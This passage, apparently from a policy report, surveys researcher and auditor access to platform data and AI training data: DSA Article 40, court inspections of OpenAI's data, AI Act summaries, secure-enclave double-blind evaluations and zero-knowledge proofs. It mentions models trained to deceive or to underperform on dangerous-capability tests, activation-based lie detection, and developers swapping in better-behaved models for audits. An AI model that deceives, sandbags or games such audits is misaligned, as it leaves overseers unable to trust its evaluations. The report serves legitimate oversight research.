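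TikTok can object only by showing that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It also has to propose another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the same purpose. Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

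| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to send a request | Irish regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes | Company | 15 days |
| Rule on the changes | Irish regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | 40 working days |

If every stage took the maximum time, the process would last about 33 weeks without an extension. The regulator can decline to take part in mediation, and its earlier decision stands if mediation fails, but the company can go to court at any point. After access begins, the regulator must keep overseeing the researchers and can withdraw their status. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, describes this as an unusual burden.

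### The first year of Article 40

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur announced in *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025) that researchers could apply for data from the end of October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data through the Dutch regulator on 28 October, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The team reports in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that it failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, it had not proved its status as vetted researchers, shown enough independence from commercial interests or provided enough evidence of security. Two team members had taken part in a pilot that examined how to run the procedure, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the result.

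Germany's Digital Services Coordinator (2026) had received nine applications for data access by late January. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the EU total had reached 49 by 19 May and that regulators were still assessing the applications. It gives no count of refusals.

By mid-September, regulators had not approved any applications. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, took this from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. According to Bruns's notes, regulators ask several rounds of questions before considering approval, and researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each one. The companies' catalogues were still "highly superficial", which made it harder to specify the data a project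 needed.

Soon after the route opened, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) warned of legal, technical and organisational barriers. The early record supports this warning, but it does not show that companies blocked vetted access. Because no applications had been approved, no company had yet received a request that it could resist. The limits on companies' objections, the most promising part of the law for an AI auditor, therefore remained untested.

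Enforcement has concerned public data instead. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including failing to give researchers proper access to public data. X challenged the decision in court in February and submitted a plan for complying in April, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported the Commission's approval of the plan in July. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, avoided a decision against it by making binding commitments.

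### Goodwill or compulsion?

So far, voluntary access has produced more research than legally required access. Facebook's voluntary projects gave academics a vast dataset and experiments on real users, while Article 40 had given nobody any non-public data in almost 11 months. The comparison is a little unfair to the law, since Social Science One also had little to offer after its first year. But it suggests that a regulator can also delay access. Because it has to protect users' privacy and be ready to defend its decisions in court, it has good reasons to ask for more paperwork and few reasons to hurry.

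An intermediary that relies on a company's goodwill cannot force it to share data, and faster administration would not change that. Social Science One could complain about Facebook's delays, but its only threat was to end a project that Facebook had volunteered for. The election team could publish its findings, but could not make Meta repeat the exercise in 2024. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. X's response suggests that fines have some effect, although the company is still contesting its fine.

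Britain also compels companies to share data. In October 2026 TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge to demands for data made by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, calls the case the first legal test of Ofcom's power to issue such requests under the Online Safety Act. The companies must give Ofcom large amounts of data about how they moderate harmful content, but the ruling does not give independent researchers access.

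The EU's route may soon matter directly for AI, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Researchers should be able to request data about the service's risks, but nobody has established whether that includes training data or a model's internals.

Neither approach guarantees that the data are complete. A company under a legal order still prepares the files itself, and could leave out half its users, as Facebook did. Another part of Article 40 may offer European regulators a remedy, since it lets them demand data for their own use and make companies explain how their algorithms work and how they tested them. A regulator could use that power to compare a sample of what researchers received with the company's own records. Social Science One had no such power, and an intermediary for AI audits would need it.

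## How have outsiders inspected AI training data?

Authors, newspapers and record companies have used American courts to inspect training data that AI developers keep secret. A judge can order a company to open its files to the people suing it, under conditions meant to stop the data leaking. This court process is a form of mediated access and, unlike Article 40, it has produced data.

Training data are hard to open to outsiders partly because the datasets are so large. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. That is roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. The data can also include personal information, copyrighted works and licensed material that the developer may not be allowed to share. They are also valuable, and developers spend up to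 tens of millions of dollars collecting and organising them, according to *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation*, an article by the American law firm Sterne Kessler.

An auditor would usually be looking for something specific:

- Test questions. If a model saw a test's questions in training, a high score may only show that it remembered the answers.
- Hazardous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, which the developer may say it filtered out.
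- Private records, such as medical notes that someone left on a public website.
- Examples that reward bad behaviour. The claim that a developer did not train its model to deceive depends mostly on these. They may not be documents at all, because much of a model's later training consists of tasks and the rules for scoring its attempts.

### Inside OpenAI's inspection room

The novelist Paul Tremblay, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors are suing OpenAI for training on their books. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on how the authors' representatives could examine the training data, and a magistrate judge adopted the agreement, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view that data.

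The representatives had to go to a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, show identification, and sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement. The data were on a computer with no connection to the internet or any shared network. Visitors could not bring in their own electronics, and they could take notes but not copy any data. TechStory adds that the visitors had to type their notes on a computer in the room, and that OpenAI's representatives would supervise the transfer of the notes to another device at the end of each day.

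Lawyers adapted most of these rules from their existing rules for inspecting an opponent's source code, and Sterne Kessler reports that parties in other cases have since borrowed OpenAI's version. Such agreements usually limit access to people cleared to see the most confidential material in the case, and let them request printouts. The developer may also have to supply a guide to how the data are organized and how to search them.

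The room resembles one of the ONS's safe rooms, but OpenAI had a large stake in what its visitors found. OpenAI could have learned what they were looking for by supervising their notes, which would matter more to an auditor with secret test questions than to authors searching for their own books.

Searching was also slow. The authors' side cancelled a search for a single work in one dataset because it was going to take more than six hours. They asked for all of English Colang, another dataset, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, which would include most novels but miss short stories and extracts.

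*AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that on 27 January 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset. OpenAI had objected that this would expose the data on a less secure system. The court therefore kept the dataset's size and technical details secret, and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal. By then GPT-4 had been in public use for 22 months, so even a successful inspection would have come too late to inform the decision to release it.

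### The lost search results

The New York Times and the Daily News, which are suing OpenAI in New York, searched its training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI supplied. The newspapers hired experts to help their lawyers search. Austin (2024), citing a TechCrunch report, says they had spent over 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024. The newspapers told the court that on 14 November OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the search results on one of the machines.

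Accounts of the damage vary. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reports that a week's worth of results was lost, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* says the newspapers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost. OpenAI disputed that it had destroyed evidence. *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024) says the parties argued over whether OpenAI had deleted the material or only reformatted it, which would mean the newspapers could run their searches again.

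Even by OpenAI's account, the newspapers suing it faced paying their experts to repeat work because OpenAI held the results. An intermediary could avoid this at fairly low cost by storing the auditor's queries and results where the developer cannot alter them.

### What courts will order

Courts have not given plaintiffs access to all training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case brought by authors, the court let the plaintiffs have datasets that Meta had used for fine-tuning but found that producing the raw data would be unduly burdensome. Sterne Kessler says the court accepted information about how Meta had gathered and filtered its data in place of some of the raw material. The firm also advises defendants that they can use the size of their data to argue against producing them. The court's limit would suit an audit about deception fairly well, since fine-tuning data are smaller and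 more likely to contain the relevant examples. It would hinder an auditor checking whether a filter had worked, who needs to see the data from before and after filtering.

The search tools also have to suit the material. When record companies sued the music generator Udio, the company let them analyse its training audio with Audible Magic, software that identifies recordings.

Inspection of training data has decided at least one case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Access to the data let the court see copied passages for itself, and in February 2025 it ruled before trial that Ross had infringed copyright.

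Personal information has mostly come up in a related dispute over people's conversations with ChatGPT. A court document in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* describes a procedure in which OpenAI draws two samples of five million rows each, tries to anonymise them and runs the keyword searches itself. The magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversation logs, and OpenAI (2025) objected.

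An auditor could use a random sample of training data to estimate how common personal details are, but would need to search the whole dataset for a leaked test question. A sample of five million rows will almost certainly include something that occurs once in every million rows, but has about a 95% chance of missing something that occurs once in every 100 million.

Judges can compel disclosure, which Social Science One could not, but they do so only for people with a legal claim and only for evidence relevant to that claim. An auditor who suspects that a model learned to deceive may have no such claim. Secrecy also limits what the public learns, since reviewers cannot discuss what they saw with anyone outside the case.

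### What a public summary reveals

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and makes developers describe their training data to everyone. Article 53(1)(d) requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what each summary must contain:

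| Source of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of and links to the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether they were text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it scraped | Names of its crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
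| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | Which models |
| Anything else, including human feedback | A description in prose |

A summary can show that a developer admits to using a particular public dataset, or to training on its users' conversations. An auditor could examine the public dataset directly. The developer also has a reason to be careful, because the EU's AI Office can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

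But no summary can show whether a particular book or test question was in the data. The template does not require developers to list individual works or give the mix of sources, and the AI Office will not check for individual works. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands. The highest band covers anything over 10 trillion tokens, so Llama 3 would share it with a model trained on a hundred times as much text. Examples that might teach a model to deceive would mostly come under human feedback or the output of other models, and developers could meet the template's requirements for these with a few sentences.

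Developers were slow to publish even this much. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

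By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the tracker kept by Blankvoort's group at AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that the group thinks should have a summary and don't. One of these is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, although the related model GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary. OpenAI may be able to explain the difference, because a single summary can sometimes cover related models.

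The group grades each summary from A+ to F. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while the small developer Pleias got A+ for both. These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, and the graders treat optional fields as compulsory. They could not compare the answers with the data, so a complete but false summary might score well. The image company Bria earned high marks partly because it says it uses only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data.

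AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Many said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so nobody could tell which pages they had used. No summary mentioned any of the sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

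The writers suing OpenAI, by contrast, said the company had already produced two training datasets taken from LibGen, a library of pirated books. Newer models may not have used such sources, so the absence of these sources from the summaries doesn't prove concealment. But Rights Alliance, which represents rightsholders, worries in *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force* that developers could report pirated libraries under "other sources", if they report them at all.

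A similar California law requires a "high-level summary". OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that left out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare such policies to nutrition labels and argue that they draw too little on research into what makes disclosure effective.

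### Searching without a copy

An auditor may be able to search training data without holding a copy. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo models and in 2025 released OLMoTrace, a tool for searching that data. It finds stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in the training data, usually within seconds.

It does this with an index called a suffix array. To build one, a computer takes every position in the data and sorts them by the text that begins there, as a dictionary sorts words. All copies of a phrase then sit next to each other. To find them, the computer looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. A list of N positions takes about log₂ N steps, which is 44 for Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. Building the index takes a lot of storage and computing, but a search like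 the abandoned one should then take seconds instead of hours.

If an intermediary hosted such an index, an auditor could submit a thousand test questions and learn how often each one appears in the data. The auditor could also search for names, phone numbers or a distinctive line from a dangerous protocol. The intermediary could return only the counts, or a few words on either side of each match. It would have to limit how much of this text each user receives, because a user could search for the end of each extract to get the next one and eventually reassemble the document.

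Sterne Kessler suggests revealing even less by comparing hashes, which are short codes practically unique to each file. The developer computes a hash of every work in its data, and the other side compares these with the hashes of its own works. This is good at finding exact copies of known files. But changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so the method would miss a book with a new title page or a test question that someone had retyped.

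Searching for exact words misses some matches, such as a test question that has been translated. It also works poorly for finding examples that reward deception, because they don't all share a phrase. To find those, an auditor would have to read samples of the fine-tuning data and the scoring rules, or have an AI model sort through them. Even a match doesn't prove that the model learned its behaviour from that document. The auditor also has to trust that the developer indexed all the training data, a problem that cryptographic proofs about training data are meant to solve.

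### What evaluators have seen

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, or even basic documents about how developers had trained their models. The deepest access they knew of consisted of API testing, some internal documents, the chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances from the company.

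The paper's contributors were in a good position to know, because they included staff of METR and Apollo Research, two of the evaluators with the most access. They also favour deeper access, which could lead them to understate what developers already allowed, but developers who were granting more had little reason to hide it.

Developers did not begin to offer evaluators training data until late 2026. Before then, lawyers for a group of novelists had probably seen more of OpenAI's training data than the people testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

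## Can secure hardware or cryptographic proofs do the intermediary's job?

The authors suing OpenAI had to let the company supervise their notes, and OpenAI had to rely on that supervision and on signed promises to stop its data from leaving the room. Computer scientists have been trying to replace this trust with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs, so that an audit could proceed without either side seeing the other's secrets.

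Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. They argue that an effective audit has to protect the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's, and that existing methods do particularly badly at protecting the auditor's. Let P_D be what the developer wants to hide and R_A what the auditor needs from the developer, and let P_A and R_D be the same things with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

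P_D ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ and P_A ∩ R_D ≠ ∅,

which means that each needs something the other wants to hide. Suppose an auditor has 500 secret questions about making pathogens. The auditor needs the developer's model, whose weights the developer won't hand over. The developer wants to know what the auditor's code will do to that model, but the code contains the questions.

The problem already limits what evaluators test. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, ran OpenAI's o3 only on their "semi-private" questions and held back the fully secret set, because sending those questions through OpenAI's API would have revealed them to OpenAI.

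A trusted organisation could take the model from the developer and the questions from the auditor, and run the test itself. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this option and another in which both sides encrypt their material and send it to a secure enclave, so that whoever hosts the test can't read it. Developers are likely to prefer the enclave, since they most fear someone else having a readable copy of the weights.

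### Inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read them. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and the operator can then read it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave avoids this. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An engineer at the cloud company who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

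Encrypting the enclave's memory doesn't keep the questions secret if the software inside sends them to the developer, so both sides need to know exactly which software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. The chip then signs the chain of hashes, from the firmware up to the application, to produce a statement called an attestation.

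From a hash alone, the auditor can learn only that some fixed piece of software is running. To find out what that software does, the auditor needs reproducible builds, in which the programmers publish their source code and ensure that anyone who compiles it gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. The auditor can read the source, compile it and compare the resulting hash with the one in the attestation, or rely on someone else who has done so. One honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

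Before sending the questions, the auditor sends the enclave a random number and checks that it appears in the signed reply, which rules out an attestation from before somebody changed the software. The reply also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, which the auditor uses to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights. The enclave then runs the model on the 500 questions, sends the answers to the recipients both sides agreed on, and shuts down.

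This works well if both sides can read all the code. But the developer's code for running its model reveals the architecture, and the auditor's scoring code may reveal what the auditor is looking for. Trask and colleagues address this by noting that even a secret model consists of ordinary, public operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. The developer can black out parts of its code as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. This assures the auditor that the hidden code cannot send the questions anywhere, without revealing what it computes.

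The auditor can black out code in the same way, but the approved list is harder to write because it also has to exclude operations that would put the developer's secrets into the auditor's results, which are supposed to leave the enclave.

### Whom both sides still have to trust

An enclave reduces the number of people who could cheat, but some still could. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break its guarantees. The manufacturer must also protect the keys it uses to vouch for its chips. The manufacturer's lowest-level software is closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild it and compare hashes, but every customer gets the same version, which makes it poorly suited to targeting one audit. A bug in any layer could undo the protection, and attestation would not reveal it, because buggy software still has a valid hash. Researchers have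 found weaknesses in several kinds of secure hardware over the years, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues acknowledge in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, and these discoveries helped the technology mature.

For most audits, these assumptions are easier to accept than a developer's promise not to look. A chip manufacturer has little to gain from helping a developer cheat on a safety test and could lose a lot of business. The assumptions are weaker when the developer also runs the cloud, as it did in the first test with real secrets.

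### Testing Gemini with secret questions

In August 2026, Google and four other organisations announced what they called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the auditor was AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had launched that January. MLCommons supplied prompts that it holds in reserve from its AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

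OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange. The procedure in Trask and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree to work together, and each prepares its own code and secret material.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. In return it gets a single privilege, which is the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
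4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
5. Both upload their code, with any redactions, and their secret material.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test once it has both approvals, and releases the result to the recipients they chose.

The Gemini test ran on one NVIDIA H100, a specialised AI processor, in Google's cloud. AVERI never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff graded them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. Outsiders therefore learned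 about the method but not about how safe Gemini is.

Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report qualifies this claim. Rewriting Gemini to use only public operations was too much work, so some of Google's code stayed proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect it or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

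AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a first trial. But each of these gaps required AVERI to trust Google, which owned both the model and the computer. AVERI had good reasons to believe that its questions stayed secret, but its confidence depended on Google's good faith as well as on cryptography. A later trial could reduce that dependence by renting the machine from another cloud company.

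In 2024, OpenMined tried an earlier version of the method on Microsoft's cloud with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial involved no secret models or data. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Both sides could see the model's architecture. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results, and people spent the rest writing, reading and approving code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) credits the trial with showing that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce joint control over an evaluation.

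In 2026, the human work of legal agreements and code review still caused more delay than hardware did, according to Trask and colleagues. They put the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, a figure they took from NVIDIA's 2023 material and did not measure themselves.

Scale is also still a problem. Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, ran on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB and would need 25 such processors just to hold it. The connections between those processors would also need encryption. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next milestone.

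### Is it the model that customers use?

Even in a double-blind test, a developer could load a better-behaved version of the model into the enclave than the one it sells. The enclave can compute a hash of the weights to identify the tested version, but customers would need some way to check that the model they are using has the same hash.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry where users can look up whether the model they are talking to has passed an audit. The auditor and the developer run a benchmark in an enclave, which signs the result. The prototype produced the expected scores at 2.2 times the cost of running the same benchmark on an ordinary processor. The lookup would mean little unless the developer also served customers from enclaves that attest to the model inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for a service that protects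 users' conversations or the model's weights in this way, so the idea is plausible, but it would require a lot of engineering work from the developer for its auditors' benefit.

### Letting the auditor look inside

Even a flawless double-blind test would give the auditor only black-box access. It protects the questions but doesn't help the auditor learn why the model answered as it did. The lie-detection experiments showed that activations from one hidden layer can be more useful than thousands of extra transcripts, at least for the kinds of lie the detector was trained to recognize.

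*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a design that would let an auditor examine a model's internal computations inside an enclave. It calls this "de facto glass-box" evaluation. The enclave keeps the weights secret while a standard interface gives the auditor analytical signals from inside the model. An exit control limits what the auditor can take away. The design has three versions that place trust in different parties, in the hope that more developers will find one acceptable.

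According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the interface is a concrete design that someone still has to build and test.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has made some progress with a similar architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that it ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave across eight processors while an interpretability tool from the UK's AI Security Institute copied out activations. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in the result, but they give timings.

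Encryption slowed the model by 33% when an interpretability tool was attached, against about 7% when it ran normally. In a normal run, the main processor records a long sequence of operations once, and the AI processor replays it with a single command for each token. The tool has to pause at every layer to copy the activations, so the two processors exchange many more messages, and encrypting each one adds delay.

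Those percentages understate the total slowdown from inspecting a model's internals. In timings on another model, a job that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds in the slower mode with the tool attached, and 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long, with encryption as well. Most of the delay would have occurred without any enclave. An auditor running a few thousand transcripts could easily tolerate it.

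Attestation also poses a problem for open-ended work. It confirms which software the enclave started with, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviour writes new code after each unexpected result. If the enclave accepts that code, the original attestation no longer covers everything it is running. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, built a prototype that splits the enclave in two. The analyst works freely in one half, using only stand-ins for the secret data. The other half holds the real data, carries out the analyst's instructions on them, and releases only what an agreed policy allows. The prototype slowed the fine-tuning of a language model by less than 5% and data analysis by less than 17%.

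Bing and colleagues had in mind companies that analyse other people's private data. In an audit, the developer's model would take the place of that data. The hard part would be writing the policy on which facts about the model's internals an auditor may see.

### How much could leave with the activations?

A rough calculation shows why that policy matters. Take a model with 70 billion parameters whose hidden layers each produce 8,192 values for every token, and store every number in two bytes. The weights then fill 140 GB. Suppose the auditor studies 3,000 transcripts of 300 tokens each, or 900,000 tokens in all. One layer's activations for a single token take up 16,384 bytes, and the rest is multiplication:

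| What the auditor takes away | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Activations from six hidden layers, for every token | 88 GB |
| Activations from one hidden layer, for every token | 15 GB |
| One average per transcript from that layer | 49 MB |
| A simple probe trained on that layer | 16 KB |
| One suspicion score per transcript | 6 KB |

The file in the top row could hold more than 60% of the weights. These sizes are upper limits on what could escape, because genuine activations record the weights that produced them very inefficiently. But an exit control that can't distinguish genuine activations from disguised weights has to treat every file as if it were full of weights.

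If the auditor instead trains the probe inside the enclave and takes away only the scores, the exported file is more than 14 million times smaller and still shows which transcripts look deceptive. An exit limit of 50 MB per audit would leave room for the averages as well. At that limit, a thief would need 2,800 audits to smuggle out the whole model.

A size limit protects trade secrets far less well. The number of layers in a model fits in one byte, and a sentence or two could describe a clever training method. To protect these secrets, the intermediary would need to have people check outputs, as trusted research environments do, or allow only a narrow list of outputs.

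### Proofs without an enclave

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim about secret data is true while revealing nothing else. It does not require secure hardware.

A small example uses the same kind of arithmetic that keeps Indian bank statements secret from the aggregators. G is a public point on an elliptic curve, and a developer has published the point X = xG. The developer wants to prove that it knows the secret number x. It picks a random number r and sends the auditor R = rG. The auditor replies with a random number c. The developer then sends

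s = r + cx,

with the numbers wrapping round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. The auditor checks that

sG = R + cX.

If the developer knows x, the two sides match, because (r + cx)G = rG + c(xG). A developer that doesn't know x could prepare an R that works for one value of c, but it would have to guess in advance which of an enormous number of possible values the auditor would send. The auditor learns nothing about x from s, because the random r hides it.

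*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extends this idea to model training. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and weights, which, like hashes, fix the contents without revealing them. It then proves that training on the committed data produces the committed weights. After that, an auditor can request a calculation, such as a check for whether a certain picture is in the data, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it did the calculation correctly.

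An auditor who searches an index of the training data can't be sure the developer included everything. A proof of training would solve this problem, because any file missing from the commitment would also have to be missing from the proven training. But the scheme reveals the model's architecture, which developers also like to hide.

The obstacle is the amount of computing required, because the developer has to turn every step of training into equations and prove them all. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than a leading language model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Even if proving an operation took only ten times as much computing as performing it, the proof would take as much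 computing as training ten more models.

Later work has looked for things that take less computation to prove. Bing and colleagues run the computation in the enclave and use a zero-knowledge proof only for the log, to show that the analyst's operations followed the agreed policy without revealing what they were. This keeps the overhead low but requires trusting the hardware again.

Recomputation, another candidate, was on the agenda with zero-knowledge proofs at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on verifying claims about AI systems. In one version, the auditor picks random stretches of the training run, repeats each from the checkpoint saved at its start, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Suppose the developer divides its training into 10,000 stretches and has lied about 100 of them. An auditor who repeats 300 at random has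 about a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the 100, using 3% of the original computation. If the developer lied about only one stretch, the chance falls to 3%. A short burst of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably, so an auditor would do better to repeat all of the final stages and sample the rest.

These methods could establish which examples and scoring rules a developer used to train its model, which is more than METR could confirm about GPT-5.6 Sol. They would not settle whether the developer had trained the model to deceive, because somebody would still have to read the rules and judge whether they reward deception. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider a related case, a developer training a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They think hardware could plausibly verify that no such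 training took place, but that doing so while preserving privacy would be very difficult.

### What still needs an institution

Technology can take over two of an intermediary's jobs, keeping each side's secrets from the other and proving which software ran. Enclaves have done both for a small model, though this still required some trust in Google. An enclave can't choose the questions or settle disputes, because it runs only what both sides have approved.

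That gives the developer a veto. It can refuse to approve the auditor's code, keep requesting reviews until the model is already on sale, or switch off the enclave if it is the host. PySyft cannot determine whether a refusal protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result. Social Science One had the same weakness with Facebook, which encryption would not have fixed.

*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using an open-source language model as the judge and running it inside the enclave. The model would read the private data, carry out commands that both parties had agreed on, and report back. In an audit about deception, it could list the developer's scoring rules that reward misleading answers. But the auditor can't see the rules and so can't tell whether the model has read them well. The two sides would also have to agree on the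 wording of the command, which could take as long as settling any other dispute.

Petrie and colleagues propose AI chips that would themselves act as the trusted third party. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could verify how people were using the chip and, if required, enforce rules. They wrote in 2025 that several technical problems remained. Somebody would also still have to write the rules, either the chip's owner or a group of governments.

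An institution could make the existing technology much more useful. It could review the auditors' standard code once and publish hashes of the approved code, which would speed up each new test. It could rent the machine so that the developer couldn't switch it off. It could also decide in advance what may leave the enclave and appoint someone to rule on exceptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place, and much of the missing work is administrative work like this.

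## What access do outside evaluators get at AI companies now?

In 2026 some AI developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, a less technical solution than an enclave. The developer gives a few evaluators desks, company laptops and some confidential information, and a contract limits what they can disclose. These embedded evaluators may have nearly as much access as an employee or much less, depending on the agreement.

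### Testing through an interface

Before then, evaluators mostly worked from outside. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), external testers of GPT-5 got early checkpoints and a selection of OpenAI's own test results. Some also got versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the chain of thought. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, whatever they found, and some declined the payment.

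In return, the testers needed OpenAI to approve their publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. Its contracts treated any work done with a model as confidential if the model was still unreleased on the proposed publication date. If a tester found something alarming in a model that OpenAI then kept for internal use, the tester needed written permission to tell anyone.

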